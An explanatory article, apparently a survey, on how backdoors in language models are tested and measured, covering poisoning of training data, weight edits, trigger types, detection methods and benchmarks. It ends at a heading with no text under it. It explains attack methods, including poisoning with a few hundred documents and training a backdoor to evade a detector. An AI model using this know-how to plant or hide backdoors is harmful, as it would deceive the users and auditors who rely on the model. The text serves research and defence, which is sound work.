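# Testing large language models for backdoors: what is measured and what remains unstudied

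## Backdoors in language models and the three questions a test can answer

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the model's input. Someone builds it in, usually by tampering with the model's training text, and the model works as its users expect when the trigger is absent. The trigger can be a word, phrase, style, topic or situation. The payload is what the model does when the trigger activates the backdoor. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans".

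A model with a backdoor might continue English text in English but switch to German after one particular phrase. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to German is the payload. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of open French and English models, reports planting such a backdoor. The developers scattered 25,600 documents containing the German trigger through trillions of tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and tested the trigger on 1,000 new web documents. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), switched to German 89.6% of the time, and the largest, with 24 billion, switched 99.0% of the time. Researchers like this payload because it is harmless and a program can score it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses it to study which internal features of a model respond to a trigger.

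*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines a backdoor in symbols. Let $x$ be a prompt, $t$ the trigger, $g(x,t)$ the prompt with the trigger applied, and $f$ the function from prompts to responses. The attacker wants $f(g(x,t)) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is the payload, and wants $f(x)$ to stay what it would have been without the backdoor. The attacker needs both conditions to hold. A model that answers every prompt in German fails the second condition, so it has no backdoor, and its owner will notice that it is broken.

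The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a small sticker. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea back further, to a trojan that Geigel put in a neural network in 2013. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), Kurita and colleagues extended the attack to language in 2020. Much of the early work on text concerned classifiers, such as models that judge whether a film review is favourable, where the payload is a wrong label. In generative models, the payload can also be a refusal, compliance with a harmful request, insecure program code or, in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), an unnecessarily long and expensive answer. The test rounds of TrojAI, a programme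 run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, also moved from images in June 2020 to review sentiment in March 2021 and large language models in April 2024.

### Training stages and an attacker's points of entry

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a large amount of text, mostly from the public web, and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token. Anyone who can get documents into that collection can poison it, meaning plant a backdoor through the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples at will and who wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The paper reports both a poison count, the number of poisoned examples, and a poison rate,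 their share of all the training data. The same count can be a very different rate in different models, as when 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Post-training turns the result into a useful assistant. Part of it is fine-tuning on sample instructions paired with good responses. Organisations often gather these samples from crowdworkers and open collections, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are hard to vet. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) considers a user who unknowingly downloads a poisoned dataset and trains on it. Another part uses preference data. People compare responses, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. An attacker can falsify these comparisons. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese,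 Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises one such attack, which needed about 5% of the labels to be false on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

An attacker who has access to the model can edit its weights (parameters) directly, without tampering with the training data. Li and colleagues describe a method that does this with about 15 samples. The attacker then puts the model on a public platform and, in the threat model of *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), has no further control over it. The person who downloads it may inspect it, retrain it or change its weights.

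Training an adapter takes less compute than fine-tuning the full model. The developer leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, $W' = W + AB$. Adapters are small files that people share freely, and they can contain backdoors. The last point of entry is a commercial fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads examples and can then use the tuned model without access to its parameters. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

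Reese and colleagues add a rarer possibility, a backdoor in the architecture, where the attacker alters a standard component of the network rather than its training data or weights. The point of entry matters when judging a study, because an experiment in which the attacker rewrites weights freely provides little evidence about an attacker who can only slip documents into a web crawl.

### Poisoned examples and kinds of trigger

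*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, separates dirty-label from clean-label attacks. Suppose the target is a classifier of film reviews. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger into unfavourable reviews and labels them favourable. A careful reader of the dataset, or a defence that searches it for wrong labels, could catch this. In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger only into favourable reviews and leaves their labels unchanged. A search for wrong labels would miss this attack because every label is correct, and only the pattern across examples links the trigger to the favourable label. With a generative model, the label is a whole response, so a dirty-label example is a prompt containing the trigger followed by the payload.

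Triggers vary at least as much. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) sort them by level: altered characters, inserted words, inserted sentences, sentence structure, meaning, style, and cues spread over several turns of a conversation. A topic is a trigger at the level of meaning because no particular word has to appear. An attacker using a style trigger might rewrite a plain question in mock-archaic English.

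Even among inserted words, the attacker faces a trade-off. In the TrojAI rounds, random words made precise triggers that a reader was likely to notice, while common phrases went unnoticed but also appeared by chance in prompts from users unaware of the backdoor. A tester should know which kind of trigger a study used, because ordinary text can activate a backdoor by accident, which a rare string hardly ever does.

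The kind of trigger also determines which search methods can work. Reese and colleagues found that their early language models would complete a fixed trigger phrase after its first word, because fine-tuning had made that sequence extremely likely. One published scanner relies on this behaviour. It lets the suspect model generate text freely and waits for the memorised trigger to appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this approach on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, so there was no fixed string for the model to reproduce. Of 512 free generations, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it.

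Some recent backdoors are triggered by changes to the model instead of by the prompt. Li and colleagues describe one that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, on any data, and another that appears when the user compresses the model to run on a smaller machine. The first has so far worked only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. No amount of prompting would reveal either backdoor before the user modifies the model.

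### Jailbreaks and lost safety training

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules even though nobody tampered with its training. It exploits an existing weakness, just as an adversarial image exploits one in an image classifier. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) classifies some attacks as backdoors even though they only place misleading examples in the prompt. Those attacks don't change the model, so it makes more sense for a tester to group them with jailbreaks.

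Safety training can also wear off after further fine-tuning, so that the model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse, or refuses harmless ones, without any trigger. Li and colleagues call this "safety alignment drift", and their experiments show that entirely benign fine-tuning data can cause it, even without an attacker.

A backdoor, a jailbreak and weakened safety training can look alike from outside, especially when the payload is compliance with harmful requests. In that case, as *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* points out, the person typing the trigger may well be the attacker's ally, and the exchange looks like any other jailbreak. Testers can distinguish the three with two comparisons. In the first, they give the trigger to a model that went through the same training without the poison. If the payload appears there too, the phrase is a jailbreak. In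 the second, they give the suspect model harmful requests without the trigger. If it complies more often than before, its safety training has weakened. Souly and colleagues made the second comparison after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), to obey harmful requests that follow a trigger. Without the trigger, the model still refused. A single attack can both plant a backdoor and weaken safety training, so a study should report both comparisons.

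### Why ordinary evaluation misses a backdoor

Gu and colleagues describe a customer who outsources the training of a network and accepts it only if its accuracy on held-out test data reaches some level $a^*$. The attacker never sees the test data but doesn't need to, because they contain none of the stickers that trigger the backdoor. The network therefore scores about as well as one without the backdoor, and a larger test set of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The backdoored sign classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

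A tester also can't find the trigger just by trying phrases until one works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mostly uses a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Even for that model, there are about 119 trillion possible three-token sequences, and the tester doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has. The tester may also fail to recognise the payload. For example, a benchmark that checks only whether answers are correct would pass a model that gives correct answers at five times the usual length.

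### Three questions

Papers on backdoors tend to announce that they test models "for backdoors", and this covers three different undertakings.

One question is whether a given training process can be backdoored. To answer it, the tester plays the attacker, choosing the trigger, the payload and the poisoned examples, controlling the training run, and knowing everything about the resulting model. The answer is yes if that model shows the payload with the trigger and behaves normally without it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each and a payload of gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100. The success proves that such a process can be backdoored, at least up to the end of pretraining. The failure shows only that this attack, with this payload,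 needed more than 100 documents, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

To test whether a defence works, the tester builds backdoored models and then tries to protect them, and so controls both the attack and the defence. Abad and colleagues sort defences by when they act (before, during or after training) and by whether they find poisoned examples in the data, judge whether a model contains a backdoor, or remove the backdoor. Other defences check or alter inputs and outputs while the model is in use. A removal defence should stop the payload from appearing and preserve the model's ordinary performance. This result also has to hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The tester also has to run the defence on clean models, because a cautious owner will apply it to those too. Reese and colleagues observe that removal always reduces accuracy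 somewhat, which on a clean model brings no benefit.

The tester needs the trigger to score the defence, but the defence must not benefit from the tester's knowledge of it, even through settings the tester tuned on the same triggers. Khilar addressed this by writing down the whole detection rule and freezing it before building the test triggers.

One of the three questions is whether a particular model contains a backdoor. An auditor who receives a finished model had no control over its training and doesn't know the trigger, the payload, or whether a backdoor exists. If the auditor finds a trigger and confirms that it works, this shows that the model contains a backdoor, but not who put it there or whether anyone did. Reese and colleagues found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn from their data without any attacker, as when an image model associates cows with grass.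 Almost nothing can establish that a model has no backdoor, since a search that finds no trigger may have missed one. Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker who directly constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection.

Khilar's own method shows how easily a result on one of these questions can be mistaken for a result on another. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from and ranks every token by how strongly the fine-tuning acted on it. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. This result measures the detector's performance on models whose triggers Khilar had planted. An auditor with an unfamiliar model gets a candidate token and still has to run the model to confirm it. Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored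 all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Against an attacker who trained the model to keep the detector's score low, the method recovered nothing, and the backdoor worked just as well.

How often a detector's flags are right also depends on how common backdoors are, so test results may not carry over to an audit. TrojAI generated 19,264 models for its rounds and put trojans in roughly half. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. About 95 of every 100 flags are right if half the models have backdoors, but fewer than 2 in 100 are if only one model in a thousand does. Nobody knows what share of the models people download have backdoors.

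### What the defender can see

Defenders differ widely in what they can access. Some hold the training data but don't know which examples are poisoned. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has the parameters but no training data, and someone who downloads an adapter may inspect only the adapter. A customer of a commercial model sees the text it produces or, at best, the probabilities of its output tokens. Li and colleagues treat access as one of the resources a defence requires, which seems right, because a customer of a closed model cannot use a method that needs the full parameters, however well it scores.

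Most defenders also need a reference for comparison. Abad and colleagues call a trusted clean dataset, kept apart from training, a standard assumption of the field. Other methods require known harmful requests with safe responses, or an earlier version of the same model. Khilar's method requires clean fine-tunes of the same original model, and five are enough. It needs them because any two fine-tunes of one model amplify many of the same tokens; the token rankings from two clean, unrelated fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Without these references, the method recovers nothing. Li and colleagues warn that a defence may fail or backfire when the defender's examples of harmful behaviour do not match the actual payload.

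An experiment by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, shows how much a result can depend on one such assumption. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing a common first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German, whether or not the name appeared. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, written without the German instruction in response to prompts that lacked the name. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many of them raised the figure to 4% at most.

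Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so either could be the trigger for German, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which rules out the task and leaves the name. The effect has limits, since a different small model, given 100,000 training examples, learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone, with 74% German answers in one run. But an auditor who received only the 5,000 suspicious lists and fine-tuned the first model on them as a check would have reported that they were harmless.

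## Measuring attack success, side effects and false activations

Testers describe a backdoor with up to four rates. Let $T$ be a set of inputs that contain the trigger, $C$ a set of ordinary inputs without it, and $N$ a set of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the model's output on $x$ shows the payload and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T} h(x), \qquad \text{false activation rate} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C} h(x),$$

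$$\text{near-trigger accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x), \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers on } C}{|C|}.$$

A low attack success rate (ASR) means the trigger often fails to produce the payload. A high false activation rate means the payload often appears in ordinary use, without the trigger. Low near-trigger accuracy means the model learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended, and low clean accuracy means it has become worse at its ordinary task.

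A backdoor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models, includes one trained to respond to various ways of referring to a particular American politician. The names of two other politicians also activated the backdoor, at rates of up to 97%. A clean test set that mentioned no politicians would have missed this.

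The names of the rates are not standard. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines clean accuracy, as above, as the share of correct answers. Souly and colleagues use the same term for the share of untriggered outputs in which their model does not switch language, which is one minus the false activation rate. A model that answered every clean question wrongly, but in English, would score 0% on the first definition and 100% on the second. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) calls the false activation rate a "false positive rate", but its "false negative rate" measures a security auditor rather than the model, as the share of poisoned instructions that the auditor fails to flag.

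The function $h$ also has to match the payload. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) points out that if the payload is needlessly long reasoning, an ASR that counts wrong answers stays near zero even though the attack works. The ASR also depends on which outputs are included in the denominator. For a backdoor that makes a model hostile to a named person, Hughes and colleagues include only the outputs that discuss the person. This excludes unrelated complaints, but a model that avoided discussing the person in 90 of 100 outputs and was hostile to them in the other ten would score 100%.

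### Deciding whether free text contains the payload

With a classifier, $h$ is a comparison of two labels. With free text, someone has to decide what counts.

String matching suits a payload that must be nearly exact to do harm. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested agents that had learned to download and run an attacker's script. They counted only outputs that contained the complete command, allowing for different options, so the script's address alone was not enough. A second model then read a sample of the matches and judged that the command would run in 98.5% of those from one kind of trigger and 93.7% of those from the other. This second check can catch false matches, but to find missed payloads a tester would also have to read a sample of the outputs that did not match.

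Missed payloads are the bigger problem when the payload is a kind of behaviour. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces two removal defences against a backdoor that makes the model answer any triggered request with a fixed apology. One defence switches off attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. With 32 heads off in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ASR was about 99% when the post counted every refusal, but about 65% when it counted only the fixed apology. The lower figure excludes rewordings of the apology, such as "we" for "I", which made up 58 of the 256 outputs, and so makes the defence seem to have worked about a third of the time.

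The other defence subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the model's internal activations, and here the post measures how far good answers return:

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1-\frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

On Llama-2, 30.5% of answers were good after removal, compared with an expected 65.6%, which gives a behavioural ASR of about 54%. This is a 46% reduction, whereas exact matching showed 95%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reduction was 28% by the behavioural measure and 75% by exact matching. Exact matching also favoured the wrong setting, subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2, where 69.5% of outputs were the same shortened apology. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. I don't think the 46% is the share of the backdoor that was removed, because the formula counts every bad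 answer against the defence, including new mistakes the defence caused, so refusals and wrong answers need separate figures.

Gibberish has no fixed wording to match, so Souly and colleagues measured perplexity instead. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

which is high when a language model gives the tokens low probabilities. The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger, and treated an average rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. They chose that threshold because the text was noticeably degraded above it. An average can hide a lot: a rise of 60 could mean 60 on every prompt, or 600 on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest. Perplexity also misses some failures altogether. A model that repeats one word forever produces useless text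 with low perplexity.

Testers usually use a second language model to judge whether a response contains harmful advice or has a hostile tone, and these judges make one kind of error more often than the other. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. Safety-trained models often refuse this way, so such a judge can inflate both the false activation rate and the ASR.

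If a judge recognises a share $s$ of real payloads and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs, a true rate $r$ appears as $r' = sr + f(1-r)$, and the tester can recover it with

$$r = \frac{r'-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s = 97\%$ and $f = 9\%$, a reported 15% corresponds to a true rate of about 7%. The correction requires error rates measured on the same kind of output, which means labelling some by hand. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture* does this for 280 outputs. The judge and the human disagreed on 24, and a second look found that the judge was wrong on 13 and the human on 11. This comparison would miss any mistakes that both made.

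Measured attack success also depends on the judge. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores its attacks with GPT-5-nano and predicts that a more advanced judge would preserve the relative trends but not the absolute scores. The difference between an ASR of 70% in one paper and 60% in another may therefore come entirely from the use of different judges.

### The four-condition control

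A test can use a clean or poisoned model, with the trigger present or absent. Even when every output is judged correctly, ASR covers only one of these four conditions, the poisoned model with the trigger present. The invented models below all have an ASR of 90%.

| Invented case | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Interaction |
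|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 2% | 3% | 4% | 90% | 85 points |
| Jailbreak phrase | 2% | 88% | 4% | 90% | 0 points |
| Weakened safety training | 2% | 3% | 89% | 90% | 0 points |

The last column comes from a decomposition that Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use. Write $g$ for the quantity of interest, with C or P for a clean or poisoned model, followed by C or T for a clean or triggered input. Then

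$$g^{PT}-g^{CC} = \underbrace{(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger effect}} + \underbrace{(g^{PC}-g^{CC})}_{\text{weight effect}} + \underbrace{(g^{PT}-g^{PC})-(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The trigger effect is the change the trigger phrase causes in an unpoisoned model. The weight effect is the change poisoned training causes when the phrase is absent. The interaction is the change that appears only when both are present, and only this change is properly called a backdoor.

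Zeng and colleagues apply the formula to a margin, the model's raw score for the attacker's label minus its score for the true one. In three dirty-label attacks on a model that sorts news articles, the trigger effect was at most 0.7 and the weight effect at most 2.9. The interaction was between 13.7 and 23.5, and made up at least 86.6% of the total in each attack.

Other attacks look much worse under this control. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested attacks whose trigger is a writing style. On film reviews rewritten as poetry, a poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label 93.4% of the time, but a clean one did so 79.5% of the time. On a hate-speech dataset, the figures were 90.0% and 88.6%. When the trigger was an inserted word, the poisoned classifier's rate on film reviews was 100% and the clean one's was 8.9%.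 The clean classifier's rate is high with style triggers partly because rewriting produces odd text on which any classifier makes mistakes. Rewriting can also change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two models on triggered inputs. This removes the trigger effect but keeps the weight effect, so it would give weakened safety training a high score. Comparing the poisoned model with and without the trigger keeps the trigger effect instead, so it would give a jailbreak phrase a high score. A tester needs all four combinations of model and trigger condition to isolate the interaction.

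Subtracting the untriggered rate can change how two attacks rank. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor against refusals had an ASR of 79% on Gemma-3-12B and 64% on OLMo-3-7B. Without the trigger, the rates were 45% and 1%, so the trigger added 34 percentage points on Gemma and 63 on OLMo.

A rate cannot exceed 100%, so if a clean model already shows the payload on 88% of triggered inputs, poisoning can add at most 12 points, however strong the backdoor is. Testers can then learn little about the attack from a small difference. They should choose inputs on which the clean model rarely shows the payload, or use a margin, as Zeng and colleagues do. Using a margin requires access to the model's raw scores and a payload that is a single label.

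Hughes and colleagues fine-tune a clean model for each configuration on the same data minus the poisoned examples. If they used the original model as the baseline instead, they would mistake the effects of ordinary fine-tuning for effects of the poison.

Replacing the trigger with irrelevant text is a useful extra check, because any added text may change a model's output. When Hughes and colleagues inserted random tokens into prompts for one safety classifier, 97% of the tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe. The real trigger had the same effect, so that effect was not evidence of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier and kept the surrounding text. On these trigger-free tasks, their poisoned agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of outputs. Clean agents never produced it, with or without the trigger.

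### One attempt and many attempts

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a prompt can produce the payload on one attempt and not on the next. Let $p_i$ be the chance of the payload on prompt $i$, and let there be $M$ prompts. The success rates in one attempt and in any of $k$ attempts are

$$\text{ASR}_1=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i, \qquad \text{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

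If an attack has an 8% chance of succeeding per attempt on every prompt, the probability of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is $1-0.92^{32}$, or about 93%. A paper could therefore report the same attack's success rate as 8% or 93%.

That conversion fails when prompts have unequal chances of producing the payload. Suppose the payload always appears on 8% of the prompts and never on the others. The one-attempt and 32-attempt rates are then both 8%, because retrying doesn't help. If half the prompts have a 16% chance and the other half none, the one-attempt rate is still 8%, but the 32-attempt rate is about 50%. For a given average, unequal chances always lower the many-attempt rate, since extra attempts are wasted on prompts that have already produced the payload.

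Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter agent with a common type of file path as the trigger. On average, the attack succeeded 10.9% of the time in a single attempt and 51.9% of the time in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10.9% chance of success, the second figure would be more than 97%. Part of the gap comes from averaging three training runs with backdoors of very different strength, and the rest comes from differences between prompts.

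The one-attempt rate is the right measure of how often a typical encounter with the trigger does harm. It is also better for comparing strong attacks, because their many-attempt rates all approach 100% when $k$ is large. The many-attempt rate is appropriate when an attacker can resend the same request and needs only one success, provided that $k$ is about the number of tries the attacker would get.

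Hu and colleagues justify 32 attempts on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users. But different users bring different tasks. If each encounter is a new task drawn at random, the simple conversion is correct, and the chance of at least one success in $k$ encounters is $1-(1-\text{ASR}_1)^k$. For a single model with a one-attempt rate of 10.9%, this chance exceeds 97% in 32 encounters, so retrying the same prompts understates the risk.

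Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, independently each time, will flag at least one of 32 outputs for about 48% of prompts, even if the model never shows the payload. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judge models against 6,442 human-verified samples, found that false positives disproportionately inflate the measured success of attacks that try many variations of a prompt. The false activation rate should use the same $k$ as the ASR. At a rate of 0.06% per output, up to about 1.9% of clean prompts would produce the payload at least once in 32 independent attempts.

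### How precise a rate is

For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

An attack success rate of 10% on 300 prompts is uncertain by about 3.4 points either way, so a score of 12% for another attack on a similar test is not enough evidence that the other attack is stronger.

The formula breaks down when nothing happens. With $\hat p=0$ it gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that the payload never appears. A better approach is to find the highest rate that would still produce no activations 5% of the time:

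$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A backdoor that never activates in 1,000 independent clean prompts could still have a false activation rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false activations in a service that answers a million clean prompts a day. In one task of *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, every program in the attack test set met the trigger condition, so the false activation rate had to be measured on 28 other samples. With so few samples, the rate could be about 10% even if none of them activated the backdoor.

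Sampling 32 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts gives 32,000 outputs, but outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. A confidence interval that treats them all as independent will be too narrow. The tester can avoid this by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their outputs, and measuring how much the rate varies.

These intervals also describe only one trained model. A second training run with a different seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, may produce a much stronger or weaker backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested their 1.7-billion-parameter agent on 995 prompts, enough to measure a rate to within about 3 percentage points, but across three seeds the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Testing one model on more prompts would not have revealed that spread. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on an image classifier and found that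 clean accuracy was mostly stable, while ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. They recommend that papers report the spread as well as the average.

### Damage that the usual tests miss

A defence can always reach an ASR of zero by ruining the model. In tests by Abad and colleagues on a dataset with 100 kinds of image, one defence cut the average ASR to 0.0% at the lowest poison rate but left clean accuracy at 3.5%. The researchers used default settings, and tuning might have helped, but judged by ASR alone the result would have looked perfect. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* therefore scores each defence on "costliness", the change in the model's general performance after the defence.

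For language models, general performance is often measured as an average score on multiple-choice tests. Many of these tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A model that has started to refuse ordinary requests can still rank the right answer first and keep the same score.

*Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture* looked for this kind of damage by having a judge grade free-text answers to ordinary instructions. On Qwen2.5, the answers began to get worse with two attention heads switched off, when the backdoor still worked on 99% of triggered inputs. With more heads off, the model gave more wrong answers and refused some harmless requests. No setting of the defence helped without also doing harm. The backdoor training had already made the model's answers worse, so a less damaged starting model might give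 a different result.

Averages can hide changes within the multiple-choice tests as well. In *ToxScreen*, the average score over four tests stayed within about 2.5% of the matched clean model's for every attack. But scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. They fell for backdoors that suppress refusals and rose for those that change the model's tone. Planting the backdoors caused these shifts, but a defence could cause similar ones.

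Many defence papers report even less. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 of them, mostly on images. About 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only about 39% reported clean accuracy. At AI conferences, the figures were about 65% and 48%. Only about 5% of all the papers reported running time, so a defence may be too slow to use without readers knowing. Three of the defences that the researchers ran themselves did not finish within ten hours in some settings. The researchers recommend timing the model with and without the defence on the same hardware.

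Most of the papers also did not discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor. The defence that left poisoned image models with 3.5% accuracy left clean ones with 3.6%.

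## What the standard benchmarks contain

A backdoor benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, models, datasets and scoring code that other researchers can rerun. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first for generative models, ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks and tried seven defences. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ran over 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks and 18 datasets, but tested no defences. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested the poisoning of preference data on 22 models. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used the user's task as the trigger. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) instead covers backdoors built in for a useful purpose.

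| Benchmark | Stage attacked | Triggers | Payloads | Largest model | Defences | Clean models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | Fine-tuning, finished weights, running model, prompt | Nonsense word, topic phrase, date, combinations of these | Wrong label, slanted opinion, fixed refusal, harmful compliance, toxicity, bias, wrong maths | 70B | 7 | Original model, with and without the trigger |
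| *ELBA-Bench* | Fine-tuning, prompt, retrieved documents | Words, phrases, sentences, instructions | Wrong label, harmful compliance, inserted code, wrong answers | 13B fine-tuned, 33B and closed models through the prompt (main results) | None | Unattacked model, on reasoning tasks |
| *PoisonBench* | Preference training | Sentences, words, punctuation, years, version numbers | Mention of a brand or political topic, worse answers | 32B | None | Same training without the poison |
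| *PoisonForge* | Fine-tuning | The task | Mention of a year, animal, place or name | 32B | None | Original model, on ordinary tasks |

### Attacks that change the model and attacks that change only the input

BackdoorLLM sorts its eight attacks into four families. Five of the attacks poison data, meaning the attacker trains an adapter on ordinary examples mixed with triggered prompts whose responses contain the payload. These five attacks use only three different triggers. One attack inserts a nonsense word at a random place in the prompt, one puts a topic phrase at the front, and one puts a date at the front. The other two reuse these triggers, either picking one at random for each prompt or putting all three into the same prompt.

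The second family, weight poisoning, has one attack, BadEdit, which edits a few weight matrices directly. The third is a hidden-state attack that adds a vector to the internal activations while the model runs. The prompt contains no trigger, and the attacker needs control of the running model. The fourth is BadChain, which puts worked examples with a false reasoning step into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

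By the definition used here, only the first two families produce backdoors, so six of the eight attacks count as backdoor attacks. In ELBA-Bench, five of the 12 attacks change only the prompt or the documents the model retrieves, and these five are the ones it runs on GPT-4, Claude 3 and other closed models. Its high scores on those models are therefore not evidence that anyone could plant a backdoor in them through training.

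BadChain's results show why the distinction matters. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-70B wrote out the false step 99.2% of the time, but its clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 0.9% because all eight worked examples in the prompt contained the step. Anyone using such a system for maths would notice that it was broken. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop with GPT-4o, from 72.5% to 4.6%.

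PoisonBench poisons preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. In one attack, the attacker adds a trigger to 3% of the prompts and has another language model rewrite the preferred response to mention, for example, a car company. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger to 5% of the prompts and swaps the two responses, so that the trained model learns to give less helpful or less truthful answers when the trigger is present.

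In PoisonForge, the attacker adds ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. All ten belong to one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and all ten responses mention a chosen kind of thing, such as a place. The task acts as a trigger, because the payload appears on that task but in fewer than 0.5% of outputs on other tasks. Sun and colleagues, however, describe this as an attack without a trigger.

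### Models, poison rates and scores

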